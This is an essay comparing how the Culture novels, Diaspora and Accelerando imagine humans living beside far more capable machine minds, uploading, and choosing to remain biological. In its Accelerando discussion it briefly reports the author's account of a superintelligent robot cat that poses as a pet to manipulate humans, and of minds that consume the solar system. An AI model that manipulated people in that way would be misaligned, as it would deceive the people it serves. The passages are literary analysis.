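# Staying biological, uploading or fading: how fiction imagines humans beside superior machine minds

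## The question and the three main novels

Science fiction writers have often imagined what becomes of people once machines think far better than humans. Many of these stories end in war or slavery. In a smaller group, war is absent or happens offstage, and humans live beside the superior machines for decades or thousands of years. These books are about whether people would keep their bodies, become software or dwindle if far abler machines looked after them well.

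The three works imagine different outcomes. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, most people keep their bodies under the care of kind machines. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, most of humanity lives as software. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), faster minds out-compete humans until hardly any remain. These outcomes can overlap, since many of Stross's characters become software and still lose out. Each outcome also depends heavily on what the author built into the world.

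### Uploading, benevolence and fading

Uploading means copying the structure of a living brain into software that runs as a mind. The process often destroys the original brain, so it is debatable whether the person has moved or has died and left a copy behind. In Stross's first chapter, researchers in San Diego upload lobsters one neuron at a time. In Egan's version, virus-sized machines upload people by taking the body apart and recording the state of the brain as they go. In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay on the background to his novels, Banks mentions people who transcribe their personalities into AIs and then "die happy", feeling that they continue elsewhere. He takes no position on whether they are right.

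Some characters who live as software never had a brain to upload. In *Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of *Diaspora*, Egan (1997) describes how a computer grows a new mind from a "mind seed", a string of a billion short instructions. Programmers translated the earliest mind seeds from human DNA.

A biological human lives in a flesh body, improved or not. An unmodified human is a biological human without engineered changes to body or mind. The two are easy to confuse when asking whether people keep their bodies, and the difference matters a good deal in Banks.

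A benevolent machine mind is an artificial mind that is far more capable than any human and wants humans to do well. This excludes a factory computer that feeds everybody but wants nothing, and a superhuman mind that ignores people. Banks argues for the kind machines in his fiction. He concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but he thinks programmers could shape the software to make cooperation more likely, and he calls it "quite possible" that such minds would help the civilisation they came from. He argues only that benevolent minds are possible, which is enough for a novel but doesn't help a reader judge how probable they are.

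Fading is the decline of humans in numbers or influence without anyone setting out to destroy them. The Culture is the happiest of the three futures, and its population grows slowly, but its starships do not need humans to run them. A reader who cares mainly about influence may therefore already see some fading there.

### The three works

Banks, a Scottish novelist, opened the Culture series with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people, about nine thousand years before the stories. Most of its people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds millions of kilometres across. Very powerful AIs called Minds run the ships and many of the habitats. Machines do all the necessary work, and human labour is close to a hobby. Banks dates the stories from roughly 1300 to 2100 AD, and Earth has no part in the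 founding, although readers sometimes take the Culture for humanity's future. He wonders whether our own species is rational enough to build anything similar. Banks is therefore imagining people very like us in a society that solved its political problems long ago.

Millennium published *Diaspora* in London in 1997. Egan, an Australian writer known for fiction that takes its physics and mathematics seriously, developed it from his 1995 short story "Wang's Carpets". It opens in 2975, some nine centuries after people began to upload in large numbers, and humanity has split into three populations. Most people are citizens, software people who live inside a polis, a computer that houses a whole society. Gleisners are software people who live in robot bodies at the pace of the physical world. Fleshers are the biological humans, some unmodified and many heavily altered. *The Encyclopedia of Science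 Fiction*, in its entry on Egan, describes the fleshers as a minority that prefers to stay embodied on Earth. A cosmic disaster destroys them early in the book. The premise is that uploading works, that people have had centuries to decide whether to do it, and that no one is in charge of the result.

Charles Stross, a British writer, says he wrote the stories that make up *Accelerando* from 1998 through 2003. *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed nine of them between June 2001 and December 2004, and Ace Books published the assembled novel in July 2005. It follows three generations of one family: Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas in a near-future Amsterdam, his daughter Amber, and her son Sirhan. Around them computing power keeps growing until minds descended from human software take the solar system apart for raw material. Human characters call these minds the Vile Offspring. The book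 is Singularity fiction, named for the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in its entry on Stross, calls the novel the genre's fullest attempt to show what the Singularity would do to human life.

### The premises side by side

Four premises do most of the work in deciding what happens to people in these books.

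| | Do superhuman minds exist? | Are they benevolent? | Can people upload? | Are matter and energy scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture novels | Yes, the Minds | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, and some do so at death | No |
| *Diaspora* | Not as rulers, though citizens can think about 800 times faster than fleshers | No ruling minds to judge; citizens do try to save fleshers | Yes, and most people live as software | Hardly, for software people |
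| *Accelerando* | Yes, the Vile Offspring among others | No | Yes, routinely | Yes, because the strongest minds want all of it |

People can become software in all three novels, but the results range from a society where most people choose not to upload to one where nearly everyone has. The technology alone therefore doesn't explain the different outcomes.

The differences in the scarcity column come from what the cleverest minds want to do with matter, since the three authors hardly differ on how much of it there is. By Banks's figures, the mass of one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals with room for perhaps 50 billion people each, or 75 trillion in all, more than twice the population he gives the entire Culture. The Culture can leave planets alone, because the loose debris of an average solar system is usually enough for at least one Orbital. Banks also thinks that any sensible AI would find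 converting the universe into copies of itself boring. Egan's software people need even less matter, and one complete copy of a polis is about ten centimetres long. In Stross's novel, by contrast, Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon are all being turned into computing matter, and Earth survives for the moment like a historic building on an industrial estate. His humans are still rich enough to lift the Boston Museum of Science into orbit and set it down on a floating city above Saturn, an expense one of them defends as "a statement". But they have no secure claim on the matter they live on once something else has a use for it.

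A clean test of the opening question would show what unmodified humans choose when they live among kind and far more capable machines, with plenty of everything and safe uploading available. None of the three novels includes all of these conditions.

Banks comes closest and meets every condition in the table, but his people are already heavily modified. Virtually everyone in the Culture is genetically engineered in every cell. A typical citizen is cleverer than unmodified people, can switch off pain, can release drugs into the blood at will and lives for 350 to 400 years. Someone who stays biological there already has much of what an unmodified human might hope to get from uploading, so their choice is weaker evidence of what we would choose. Some Culture people prefer to stay nearer the original human form, but Banks mentions them only in passing.

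Egan's *Diaspora* has no machine rulers. In Konishi, the polis where the novel begins, new minds are created by software that is not conscious and that, Egan says, the citizens programmed themselves. Once a new mind becomes aware of itself, it gains citizenship, and nobody can alter it without its consent. This is about as far from rule by a superintelligence as a society of software can get. Fleshers, the novel's biological people, could fairly call the citizens superhuman, since they think 800 times faster. But the citizens are still people, with human ancestors and human quarrels, and they do not run the fleshers' lives. *Diaspora* can therefore show what humans do when uploading is freely available, but it offers little on what they would do under a guardian.

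The superior minds in *Accelerando* have the guardian's power but not its kindness. Some readers have found the book fairly cheerful, as in the LessWrong forum post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*. Stross replied in the comments that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that. By his account, Aineko, the family's robot cat, is a superintelligence that takes the form of a pet because humans are easier to manipulate that way, and it "is not benevolent". Posting as cstross on the forum Hacker News, he said that the whole human species is extinct by the end, apart from simulations. An author's later comments don't settle how to read a novel, and even a careful reader could miss the point about the cat. The text leaves much less doubt about the Vile Offspring. Amber runs for office on a promise to evacuate everyone before the Offspring "reprocess us into computronium",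 which is matter rebuilt to do nothing but compute.

No single book isolates the factor in question, so we have to compare across books, and the table helps somewhat. The Culture novels and *Diaspora* agree on uploading and very nearly on scarcity, and the large remaining difference is the Minds. This doesn't establish that people with kind guardians keep their bodies and people without them leave for the polis, because Banks also says that the Culture has passed through eras when people lived much of their lives in something like cyberspace, and that its present taste for bodies is probably temporary. In another millennium, the Culture might have looked more like Egan's world. Comparing the Culture with *Accelerando* is even harder, because the kindness of the minds and the demand for matter both change. Neither work shows whether kind minds would have protected people in a solar system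 where every gram was in demand, or whether unkind minds with no use for the matter would have left people alone. Stories by other writers fill part of this gap by varying the premises further, most usefully by pairing a kind machine with the uploading of everyone.

In all three works, unmodified humans are marginal figures and rarely the heroes. *Accelerando*, as quoted in the LessWrong post, puts the human population at about ten billion at the height of the change, with eight in ten swept up in it. Later, some two billion "mostly unmodified" people are left scrambling in the wreckage. In Egan's novel, fleshers are a minority, and unmodified fleshers are a minority of those.

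### Meaning, status and agency

People want more from a future than survival and comfort, and the three authors disagree most about what else a human life would contain. Each makes assumptions about meaning, status and agency, often without arguing for them.

Meaning is whatever makes a life seem worth living to the person living it. For humans living beside superior machines, the pressing question is whether they can still feel useful. Banks writes that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and he thinks Culture humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. His remedy is Contact, the small branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. Its good works let everyone else feel useful indirectly, though this may not be enough.

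Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, while moral status is the claim to be treated as mattering at all. Humans in Banks's Culture can have low status and still have high moral status. Banks describes those aboard a starship as ranking somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", yet killing one of them is the worst crime the Culture recognises, and a drone accompanies a murderer for life to prevent a second offence.

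Agency covers control over one's own life, a say in common decisions, and the power to make a difference. Citizens of the Culture have a great deal of control over their own lives, since nothing there is compulsory. They also have a say in common decisions. Anyone may call a vote on anything, and everyone affected may take part, human or machine. They have less power to make a difference, because machines usually carry out what the voters decide. Banks remarks that on a starship even the most arrogant Mind will at least pretend to listen to its guests. In *Accelerando*, the gap between having a say and making a difference is wider. The refugees on Saturn hold a real election, complete with fund-raising parties, but when their world becomes uninhabitable depends on minds that have no vote and don't need one.

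## Remaining biological by choice in Banks's Culture

Most people in Banks's Culture never leave their bodies, though they could whenever they liked. Banks described this choice in a 1994 essay, and the novels he published over the next eighteen years complicated it. Culture bodies are not much like ours, which makes the choice less odd than it looks for a civilization that has had thousands of years to develop something better than flesh.

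### The body they keep

Genofixing, Banks's word for the engineering that Culture people inherit, covers thousands of changes to the original human form. A typical baby is born with a better immune system, sharper senses and no inheritable diseases, and will recover fully from wounds that would kill or cripple us. The drug glands in the central nervous system cause no side effects or addiction. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, gives the example of Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), who can choose among up to three hundred drugs from these glands. He uses Sharp Blue, an unpopular one that gives no pleasure but makes complicated things look simple. Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’* (2017), a doctoral thesis on the series, describes an agent in *Matter* (2008) who takes quickcalm to delay her reaction to a trauma until she is out of danger.

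Changing sex takes about a year. A person starts the change by running through a mental code in a trance, or just by wanting it for long enough. By convention, each person bears one child in their lifetime.

Pain control is less uniform than the essay suggests. In *Consider Phlebas*, a character named Fal falls while climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day. Roberts (2014) asked Banks in an email interview how this fitted with people being able to switch pain off. Banks answered that not everybody has the full set of controls and not everybody uses what they have. He added that switching off pain is like ignoring the red warning light on a car, because the fault is still there.

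Culture people grow up at roughly our pace until their mid-twenties and then hardly age for three hundred years. After that they age faster and die. *Excession* (1996) gives the same total lifespan as the essay. Norman points out that the mind keeps developing while the body barely changes. At the usual funeral, a drone sends the corpse into the core of the local sun, and its particles take a million years to reach the surface.

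Accidents are not much of a danger either. Nearly everyone carries a terminal, a small device that links its owner to the local machines. *The Player of Games* mentions true stories of people who fell off cliffs and whose terminals relayed their screams in time for a drone to catch them.

### What they turn down

Nobody in the Culture has to die at four hundred. Some people choose biological immortality, and others choose transcription into an AI, Banks's version of uploading. Others go into Storage, a suspended state, and set their own conditions for waking. They might ask to wake every century, at ever longer intervals, or only when something really different is happening. *Excession*, in a passage that Leach quotes, adds two more choices. People can join a group mind or accept one of the standing invitations left by certain older civilisations, although nobody in the Culture really understands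 what these involve.

People in the Culture can avoid death without uploading, either by becoming immortal in their own bodies or by entering Storage, which only pauses the body. Most people's acceptance of death and their choice to stay biological therefore need separate explanations.

Banks attributes the Culture's acceptance of death to its philosophy. Nothing lasts forever, including the universe, so people see death as a part of life that gives the rest its shape, and they think it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. Not everyone shares this attitude. The heroine of *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) has to find the oldest person in the Culture, a man more than nine thousand years old.

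Banks explains the bodies mostly by fashion. Besides the ages of virtual living, the Culture has had ages when people engineered themselves and their children into physically distinct sub-species, and remnants of each wave survive. Tastes in travel changed too. Physical tourism shrank drastically just after the Culture perfected virtual reality, but by the time of the stories up to a tenth of all citizens may be travelling in space at once. Banks does not explain why these tastes changed.

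*Look to Windward* (2000) supplies a motive for attending events in person, though not specifically for staying biological. Simulations in the novel are so good that they include artificial cues to remind people that they are not real. When a famous composer is about to premiere a piece on one Orbital, anyone could experience it perfectly from home, but people want stadium seats so badly that they invite guests they can't stand to dinner in exchange for tickets, and in effect reinvent money. In The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), the critic Alan Jacobs argues that perfect simulation makes the real thing more desirable. The scene is believable, since people already pay a great deal to hear live music that they could play at home. However, a software mind in a robot body could sit in the stadium too, and the Culture's drones are roughly such minds.

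### Copies, afterlives and the Sublime

Death is less final in the novels than in the essay. Culture people can back up their minds as digital information, as Leach notes, so a person may survive even if their brain is destroyed. In *Surface Detail* (2010), Lededje, an enslaved woman murdered on a planet outside the Culture, wakes aboard a Culture ship that has received a copy of her mind. The ship could have run her as software indefinitely, but she goes back into a body.

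Banks told Roberts that regrowing a limb would leave a person unchanged, but regrowing a brain without the information it had held would produce somebody else. He said that the location of the information is what ultimately matters, although he also called embodiment vitally important. Culture people who agree with him have no reason to fear that transcription would kill them, so if they refuse it, their reasons must concern what life is like afterwards. Some may disagree with him, and the essay's remark that transcribed people die happy is consistent with their doubts.

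The novels also give a reason to be cautious about uploading, which is that a software mind depends on whoever runs the machine. Several civilisations in *Surface Detail* run virtual afterlives for their recorded dead, and some of these are hells, which Physics Today's *computing hell* compares with a medieval monk's picture of a man shut inside a glowing stove. The dispute over the hells eventually spreads from the simulations into the real galaxy. *Look to Windward* has a gentler afterlife, in which the dead of an alien people, the Chelgrians, survive as stored minds in a heaven that their own Sublimed kin maintain. In a 2010 interview, available as GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, Banks said that people in a virtual afterlife still have an off-switch, because the machinery sits in the ordinary universe. This is a fair reason to keep a body in a dangerous galaxy, but it counts for less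 inside the Culture, where the Minds look after the bodies as well.

Subliming cannot be undone. Banks described it to Roberts as leaving the universe of matter for a state of pure energy in the hidden dimensions of string theory, and insisted that there was nothing religious about it. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, as Glenn (2022) outlines in *HADRON AGE SF (45)*, the Gzilt, an ancient people who helped to set up the Culture but declined to join it, decide collectively to Sublime. Citizens carry a device that counts down the days until they do.

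Accounts differ on whether people who Sublime can return. Banks said in the GamesRadar+ interview that they have chosen to vanish without a link to reality. According to *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M Banks* (2012), a review of the later novel, return is possible but hardly anyone except an occasional AI attempts it. Banks may have changed his mind between the interview and the novel.

### The implied argument

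Banks never sets out a formal argument that people could rationally prefer to stay biological, but the essay and the novels together suggest one:

1. Immortality, uploading and Storage are free to anyone in the Culture, and they work.
2. Nobody presses people to accept or refuse them.
3. Most people stay biological for some centuries and then die.
4. When people can freely have either of two things and keep choosing the same one, they prefer it.

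People can therefore have a stable preference for staying biological, even when they have the means to do otherwise.

The first and third premises are facts of Banks's world. The best support for the second comes from Linter, a Culture citizen who leaves in the opposite direction. In "The State of the Art" (1989), he has his drug glands removed so that he can live as an ordinary human on the Earth of 1977. He thinks Earth people are more natural because they live as they have to. The ship responsible for him disagrees with his decision but lets him stay, because it can't reasonably conclude that he is mad.

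Nothing is compulsory in the Culture, but social pressure is harder to rule out. The Culture has no laws, and by Banks's account manners serve much of the same purpose. People stop speaking to offenders or inviting them to parties. If it is bad manners to treat death as unnatural, then somebody who talks at dinner about wanting to live forever will meet some mild disapproval. The pressure isn't enormous, because a person can become immortal without talking about it.

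The fourth premise has a more ordinary weakness, which is that people tend to stick with what they already have. Every Culture human starts life in a body and has to arrange any transcription. In Egan's *Diaspora*, by contrast, most people already live as software and continue to do so. A fairer test would be whether people raised as software, with the same freedom and comforts, would move into Culture bodies. The return from the ages of virtual living suggests some would, and it is probably the best evidence of a real preference that Banks offers.

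### Why die, and why stop growing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the best-known complaint about life in the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), a post in a series about what would make a future worth living in. He does not understand why people in perfect health would choose to die after four hundred years, or why they never get smarter, when it seems obvious to him that they ought to grow into Minds over time. He suspects the two puzzles are connected.

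He is probably right about the connection. A person whose abilities stay fixed for three centuries may well eventually feel that there is not much left to do, and then the idea that death gives a life its shape makes some sense. But someone who kept growing would not have that reason to stop. Banks's philosophy of death may therefore depend on the fixed intelligence, which the essay does not explain at all. Leach notices the same gap, remarking that Banks extends his citizens' lifespan to several times ours but does not separately address extending their capacity.

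One reply is that people can grow by joining a group mind or having themselves transcribed into an AI. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post thought that becoming a Mind would be a reasonable choice on one's deathbed. The essay describes something close to this, though a personality copied into an AI need not become any cleverer. Most people don't choose this option, so the puzzle remains.

Norman's thesis helps more, because it describes Culture citizens as wanting to improve their humanity, not transcend it. On this view, a Mind with a citizen's memories would not be a grown-up version of that citizen, and a person could decline to become one for the same reason that a happy village doctor might decline to become a head of state. This preference is coherent, but it is hard to believe that nearly thirty trillion people would share it, and Banks doesn't explain how they come to.

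The novels suggest that a long life matters most to those who can't have one. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Contact offers murderous rulers the Culture's anti-ageing treatment, the one thing their wealth and power can't buy, on condition that they stop killing. People who have had more than three hundred healthy years accept death more easily. Even immortal machines sometimes choose to die. In *Look to Windward*, a Mind destroys itself after making sure that a chosen successor will look after its Orbital. These examples make Banks's picture consistent, but they wouldn't persuade Yudkowsky, who would say that the characters choose death because their author wanted them to die.

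A commenter under the same post gave a simpler explanation, that Banks had only a human brain and so couldn't write superintelligences. If his characters' minds had kept growing, he and his readers would soon have been unable to follow them. If this is why Culture people stay as clever as they were at twenty-five, their fixed intelligence reflects the needs of novels and is very weak evidence of what people would choose.

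### Who is left to ask

Another of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that the Culture is an aberration in its own universe, since most civilisations that advance far enough to Sublime do so. The Culture could Sublime but stays in human form. The commenter attributed this to strong cultural habits that reinforce themselves because dissenters leave before they can influence anybody. If so, the choice to stay would reflect the taste of the people who remained rather than a general human preference.

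Parts of the essay support this. Some people renounce the Culture for a society that offers rewards they can't get at home, and lose access to Culture technology when they leave. At the start of the Idiran War, the background to *Consider Phlebas*, ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and the losing minority declared itself neutral. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals are still outside the main Culture as a result. But the claim that Culture humans are biological is close to true by definition, because Banks treats genofixing as the surest sign that someone belongs to the Culture, and a person transcribed into an AI presumably no longer counts as one of its humans. Banks doesn't say how many people have uploaded.

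But the selection argument doesn't work equally well for every way of leaving. The Gzilt Sublime as a whole people on an agreed day. If ordinary people can only go together, a restless dissenter can't Sublime alone and would have to leave some other way.

Banks's remarks on population also suggest a limit on how many people leave biological life early. One child per person is exactly enough to replace everybody, and he says that in practice the population grows slowly. The Culture doesn't encourage immigration, so the population would shrink if large numbers moved into software or to other civilisations while they were young and childless. It would not shrink if they left in their fourth century, when they had already had their child and would otherwise soon have died. This argument relies heavily on a convention that Banks mentions only in passing. If we accept it, many people could depart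 at the end of life, but not many could give up their bodies early. Selection could then be hiding how Culture lives end, while most people do spend their first three centuries in the flesh.

Banks told Roberts that the Culture has decided to forgo Subliming, "for a while at least", because it is ultimately a selfish act and there is good to do in the physical universe. This wish to be useful explains why the Culture's people remain in the galaxy, but not why they remain biological, because a software person could be just as useful.

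### A taste that will probably pass

The remaining objection is that Culture people like their bodies because Banks decided that they should. He could as easily have written that ninety per cent of them upload at thirty. Subliming looks especially convenient, since it removes the godlike elder civilisations that would otherwise overshadow the plot. One of Yudkowsky's commenters called it a literary dodge, and Banks more or less agreed. In *The Hydrogen Sonata was published in 2012*, a page on his official website, he says that he did not think much about Subliming at first and that it "just gave me an out for civilisations" that would otherwise have had to collapse. He worked out the details after readers kept asking.

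A fictional choice can still show that a way of life is coherent, and Banks is better at showing this than his critics admit. He argues, for instance, that when changing sex is easy and one sex has the better life, people will drift towards it until society notices and corrects the unfairness. He treats drug glands similarly, because if most people choose to spend most of their time drugged, something must be wrong with reality. He doesn't apply the idea to uploading, but it fits. In a society where anyone can leave for a virtual life, a sudden increase in people leaving would be a sign that ordinary life had become worse than it should be. The low demand for uploading would therefore be a sign that life in the Culture is good, though not that bodies are better than software.

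Banks also describes the taste for bodies as less stable than the argument needs. He writes that in matters of sex and drugs the Culture reached a rough steady state thousands of years ago, which should last for thousands of generations, but he calls the present taste for bodies probably temporary. Together, the two passages describe a society whose good conditions are stable but whose taste for bodies comes and goes. They support the weaker conclusion that when people are safe and free, many of them keep returning to a preference for staying biological.

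People in the Culture have returned from cyberspace and from non-human bodies, but almost nobody returns from the Sublime, where millions of civilisations have already gone. Given enough time, a society that sometimes considers leaving for good will probably do it. Banks expected this of the Culture, saying in the GamesRadar+ interview that it can't be around forever and that leaving others like itself behind when it goes will be, in a way, its final triumph.

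## Living as software in Egan's Diaspora

Unlike most people in Banks's Culture, who could give up their bodies but don't, most people in Egan's *Diaspora* gave theirs up to live as software nine centuries before the story begins. Hardly any of their descendants want bodies again, and the minority who still live in the flesh refuse to leave it.

### The people of 2975

The biological people, or fleshers, vary widely. In a review of the novel, Yee (2000) separates the statics, who have tried to stay close to the ancestral human form, from the exuberants, who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. Some exuberants have longer lives or better brains, and some can live in the sea. Others, the dream apes, descend from people who bred out speech and some higher mental functions, which a critic in The New Atlantis describes as an attempt to get closer to nature.

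The exuberants are so unlike one another that no worldwide flesher civilisation is possible. The bridgers are fleshers who try to repair this by altering their own minds to form a chain of intermediate types between the strains. Orlando Venetti is a leader of one of their colonies, near the ruins of Atlanta, where he lives with his partner, Liana Zabini.

Gleisners take their name from the company that designed their robot bodies. They live mostly in the asteroid belt, and Egan implies that they agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers. They keep to the pace of the physical world because they think the citizens of the polises have become remote and self-absorbed.

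Gleisners and fleshers are both tiny minorities compared with the citizens, and Kirkus Reviews (1997) calls them equally rare. Each polis has a charter that sets out its goals and its attitude to the physical world, and citizens who stop agreeing with it can move to another polis. Konishi, buried two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, focuses mostly on mathematics and philosophy, while Carter-Zimmerman focuses on physics and the real universe. Most citizens have no gender, and Egan uses the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis" for them.

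The polises filled up during the Introdus, the mass move into software that began in the late twenty-first century. The same word also means a dose of the virus-sized machines that chemically turn the brain into a crystalline computer. Some people refused to upload. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, on a forum for science fiction world-builders, stevebowers (2018) remarks that the fleshers, who descend from those people, are philosophically opposed to uploading but are not Luddites. By 2975 the two populations have had nine centuries to sort themselves by preference, much as the Culture may have lost its restless members.

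Citizens can also live much faster than fleshers. The novel's glossary defines one tau as the time in which a citizen can live through one second of experience. With the hardware of 2975, that is about an eight-hundredth of a real second, so citizens could have lived through some 741,000 years in 910 calendar years. An hour's conversation with a flesher would last a citizen at full speed about 33 days. Nobody has to live at that rate, and the citizens of one polis, Lokhande, run so slowly that they can watch continents drift.

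### Growing a mind with no parents

Egan's Konishi grows its citizens from mind seeds, and most have between one and twenty parents. Roughly every million million tau, or about forty years in the outside world, the conceptory, the program that creates the children, also makes one with no parents. The founders who translated DNA into software kept the broad functions of brain development but dropped the biochemical detail, which lost some human variety. Konishi would stagnate without new variations, but careless ones could drive a child insane. An orphan has nobody to resemble, so the conceptory can use it to try new variations.

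The seed consists of a billion six-bit instructions. Six bits allow 64 different codes, the same as the number of three-letter words in DNA, and the whole seed holds about as much information as a human genome. Egan presumably chose these figures to match DNA. A few dozen instructions in a row make a shaper, a small program that builds part of the growing mind, and a seed contains fifteen million shapers.

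The seed's infrastructure fields, where only one code is known to work, build the architecture that all citizens share. Trait fields offer a choice of codes with known effects, from temperament down to details that matter less than the creases on a palm. In the indeterminate fields, nobody has tried more than one code. To create an orphan, the conceptory sets the trait fields at random, then picks a thousand indeterminate fields and sets those at random too. It usually can't predict the result, because predicting an altered seed's effects takes exactly the same computation as growing the mind.

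The mind grows in the womb, a virtual machine that carries out the seed's instructions. The first shapers fill an empty memory with overlapping waves of numbers until the pattern is irregular enough to provide landmarks. The seed then scatters a hundred identical copies of itself across the memory. One instruction makes the womb skip ahead to a different place in each copy, depending on the numbers around it, so copies in different places run different shapers and start different regions of the mind. Egan took the idea from embryos, where chemical gradients determine whether similar cells form a head or an abdomen. By the eighth round there are a hundred trillion copies. Some stop building and send meaningless pulses through the half-made networks. Shapers keep the junctions where pulses arrive together and dismantle the rest.

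By round two hundred the orphan has two finished channels for incoming data: gestalt, descended from vision, and linear, descended from hearing. An inborn bias steers it to the polis library, where it first finds a picture of a lion with the word for it. It calls these up repeatedly until it gets bored. By round five hundred it has ten thousand small recognisers, each responding to one word or image. These link up, so that seeing a lion primes the recogniser for licking cubs or chasing antelope, and the orphan starts to expect things. By round one thousand the links have become symbols, which can set one another off without a lion being shown. By round two thousand, after about ten minutes of outside time, the symbols are competing for the output channels, which feed back into the input, and the orphan hears itself think "Lion chasing antelope."

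The orphan still doesn't know that it exists, and Egan makes that discovery depend on other people. After about five thousand rounds, a newly active part of its mind drives it to look for something that responds to it. The library never does, so the orphan wanders until it finds a public square where three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, tolerate it and teach it a naming game. When Gabriel points at the orphan, it steps back to see what he is pointing at and sees a fourth figure, whose movements it is strangely able to predict every time. The figure is the orphan itself. It takes the name Yatima, the Swahili word for orphan, from a library scene in which someone comforts a motherless lion cub.

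To make sense of Inoshiro's teasing, the orphan builds a rough model of Inoshiro's mind, first by copying its own plans and then by correcting the copy when its predictions fail. Later Blanca takes the orphan to see the gleisners nudge an asteroid off course. The orphan flies alongside the rock to show the crowd where it is heading, then realises that they already knew. Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks the orphan did this, and the orphan answers that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. It does know its own thoughts for certain, and its model of itself merges with the mind that holds the model. The conceptory's 5,023rd check finds that the orphan meets the polis's definition of self-awareness. The womb becomes Yatima's exoself, a shell that only Yatima can reprogram, and Egan's narration switches from calling the orphan "it" to calling Yatima "ve".

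Egan claims in this chapter that a software person can be native to software. Yatima is not a copy of anyone, so the question of whether uploading kills the original doesn't arise. Egan reasons that a genome is a recipe for growing a brain, so anyone who can translate the recipe doesn't need to scan a finished brain. Other polises go further and assemble citizens from standard parts without growing them. Yatima still has a great deal of human ancestry. Konishi's senses descend from ours, and the icons citizens show one another, however wildly decorated, all have the underlying form of a two-legged ape.

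The chapter doesn't answer readers who doubt that software can be conscious. The conceptory checks only the architecture, and Egan narrates the last moments from the software's point of view, which assumes that it has one. He deliberately left out the related argument over copied minds. In a 1998 interview, published on his website alongside Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), he told Carlos Pavón that one reviewer had complained about its absence, and that he had already covered the subject in other books.

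Konishi's dividing line, self-awareness, also looks risky. Until an orphan reaches it, the conceptory is ready to stop its growth at the first sign of damage. In another interview on the same page as Farr's, Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe that we might produce conscious software before we know it and make it suffer. The people of Konishi may be doing this every forty years, because an orphan can be bored, startled and frustrated before it becomes self-aware.

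### The burst and the rescue

Inoshiro, a proud delinquent, suggests visiting the fleshers. The two friends load themselves into abandoned gleisner robots and walk into the bridger colony, where Orlando and Liana welcome them.

Years later Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, finds that two neutron stars in the constellation Lacerta have collided, seven million years earlier than expected. The gamma rays will reach Earth within four days. Yatima and Inoshiro return to a conference of fleshers and urge them to upload, or at least to take shelter. Many refuse or don't see the urgency in time. A static diplomat convinces others that the visitors have come to trick or force them into the polises. The burst wrecks the atmosphere, and a mass extinction follows. The polises and the gleisners survive because their hardware can withstand cosmic radiation. For the next few years, citizens and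 gleisners search for survivors, who are suffocating, starving or slowly being poisoned, and offer to upload them.

The fleshers at the conference are healthy and free to say no, but they can't check what they are told. The only evidence comes from a detector on the Moon, and the messengers represent a society that would be glad to have them. The warning also contradicts accepted physics, so disbelieving it isn't stupid. The fleshers also have far less time to think than polis citizens, who at full speed could fit nearly nine years of thinking into four days, though Yatima and Inoshiro, in their borrowed robots, have to argue at flesher pace.

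The survivors no longer doubt the warning, but they are dying. Consent given to avoid death can still be valid, and we usually accept it from a patient who agrees to lose a leg to gangrene. That consent would be worthless if the surgeon had caused the gangrene or was withholding a drug that would cure it. The citizens didn't cause the burst and, as far as the story goes, can't restore the air. The survivors' consent is therefore enough to permit the upload, provided they can still think clearly, which starvation and bad air make doubtful. It tells us very little about whether they prefer software to flesh, because they can no longer have a healthy life in the flesh.

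To someone who thinks destructive uploading is death, the rescuers are offering a quick end and a stranger with the same memories. Uploading under pressure might mean abandoning a lifelong conviction at the last moment. Neither choice can be undone, but an uploaded person who regrets it can still move to a robot body or choose to die, so someone who is merely unsure has a good reason to accept.

Orlando doesn't choose to be uploaded. He is mortally wounded in the storms after the burst, in which Liana dies, and Yatima uses an Introdus on him by force, although ve comes from a polis where nobody may alter a citizen's mind without consent. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a reader's notes on the book, describes this as killing him to scan him. Emergency doctors similarly treat patients who can't speak, on the assumption that most people want to live, but they are not supposed to assume this about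 someone who is known to refuse the treatment. Orlando had lived as a flesher by conviction, which isn't quite the same as refusing a rescue, so his case falls somewhere between those two.

Kirkus Reviews counts him as the only flesher saved. He goes on to have a son, Paolo, and joins the expedition to the stars, where his bridger training lets him make the first real contact with an alien intelligence. Much later the reader learns at second hand that this copy of him has killed himself, for reasons Egan does not give.

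### The case for uploading, and the loaded dice

Diaspora focuses mostly on the durability of life as software. In the first chapter, Inoshiro says that a slip of the gleisners' laser could kill the fleshers, but the citizens would be all right because "we're backed-up all over the solar system". When the burst later devastates the fleshers, the citizens survive.

Software people survive the gamma-ray burst in Diaspora largely because of where they are and how they have prepared. Their machines are shielded, Konishi's lie deep underground, and copies exist elsewhere. The gleisners, who live in robot bodies, survive too. The fleshers die because they all live on the surface of one planet. If a burst hit the Culture, its biological people would lose some Orbitals and carry on. The disaster is an argument for living in many places, which is much easier for software people than for people made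 of flesh, since a copy of a whole polis is small enough to hold in one hand.

Speed is less of an advantage than it seems, because citizens get vastly more experience per year but lose touch with anything slow. When the newborn orphan finds a live picture of lions, the lions seem frozen, and the orphan soon moves on. The better argument for living as software is that citizens, unlike fleshers, can choose their speed.

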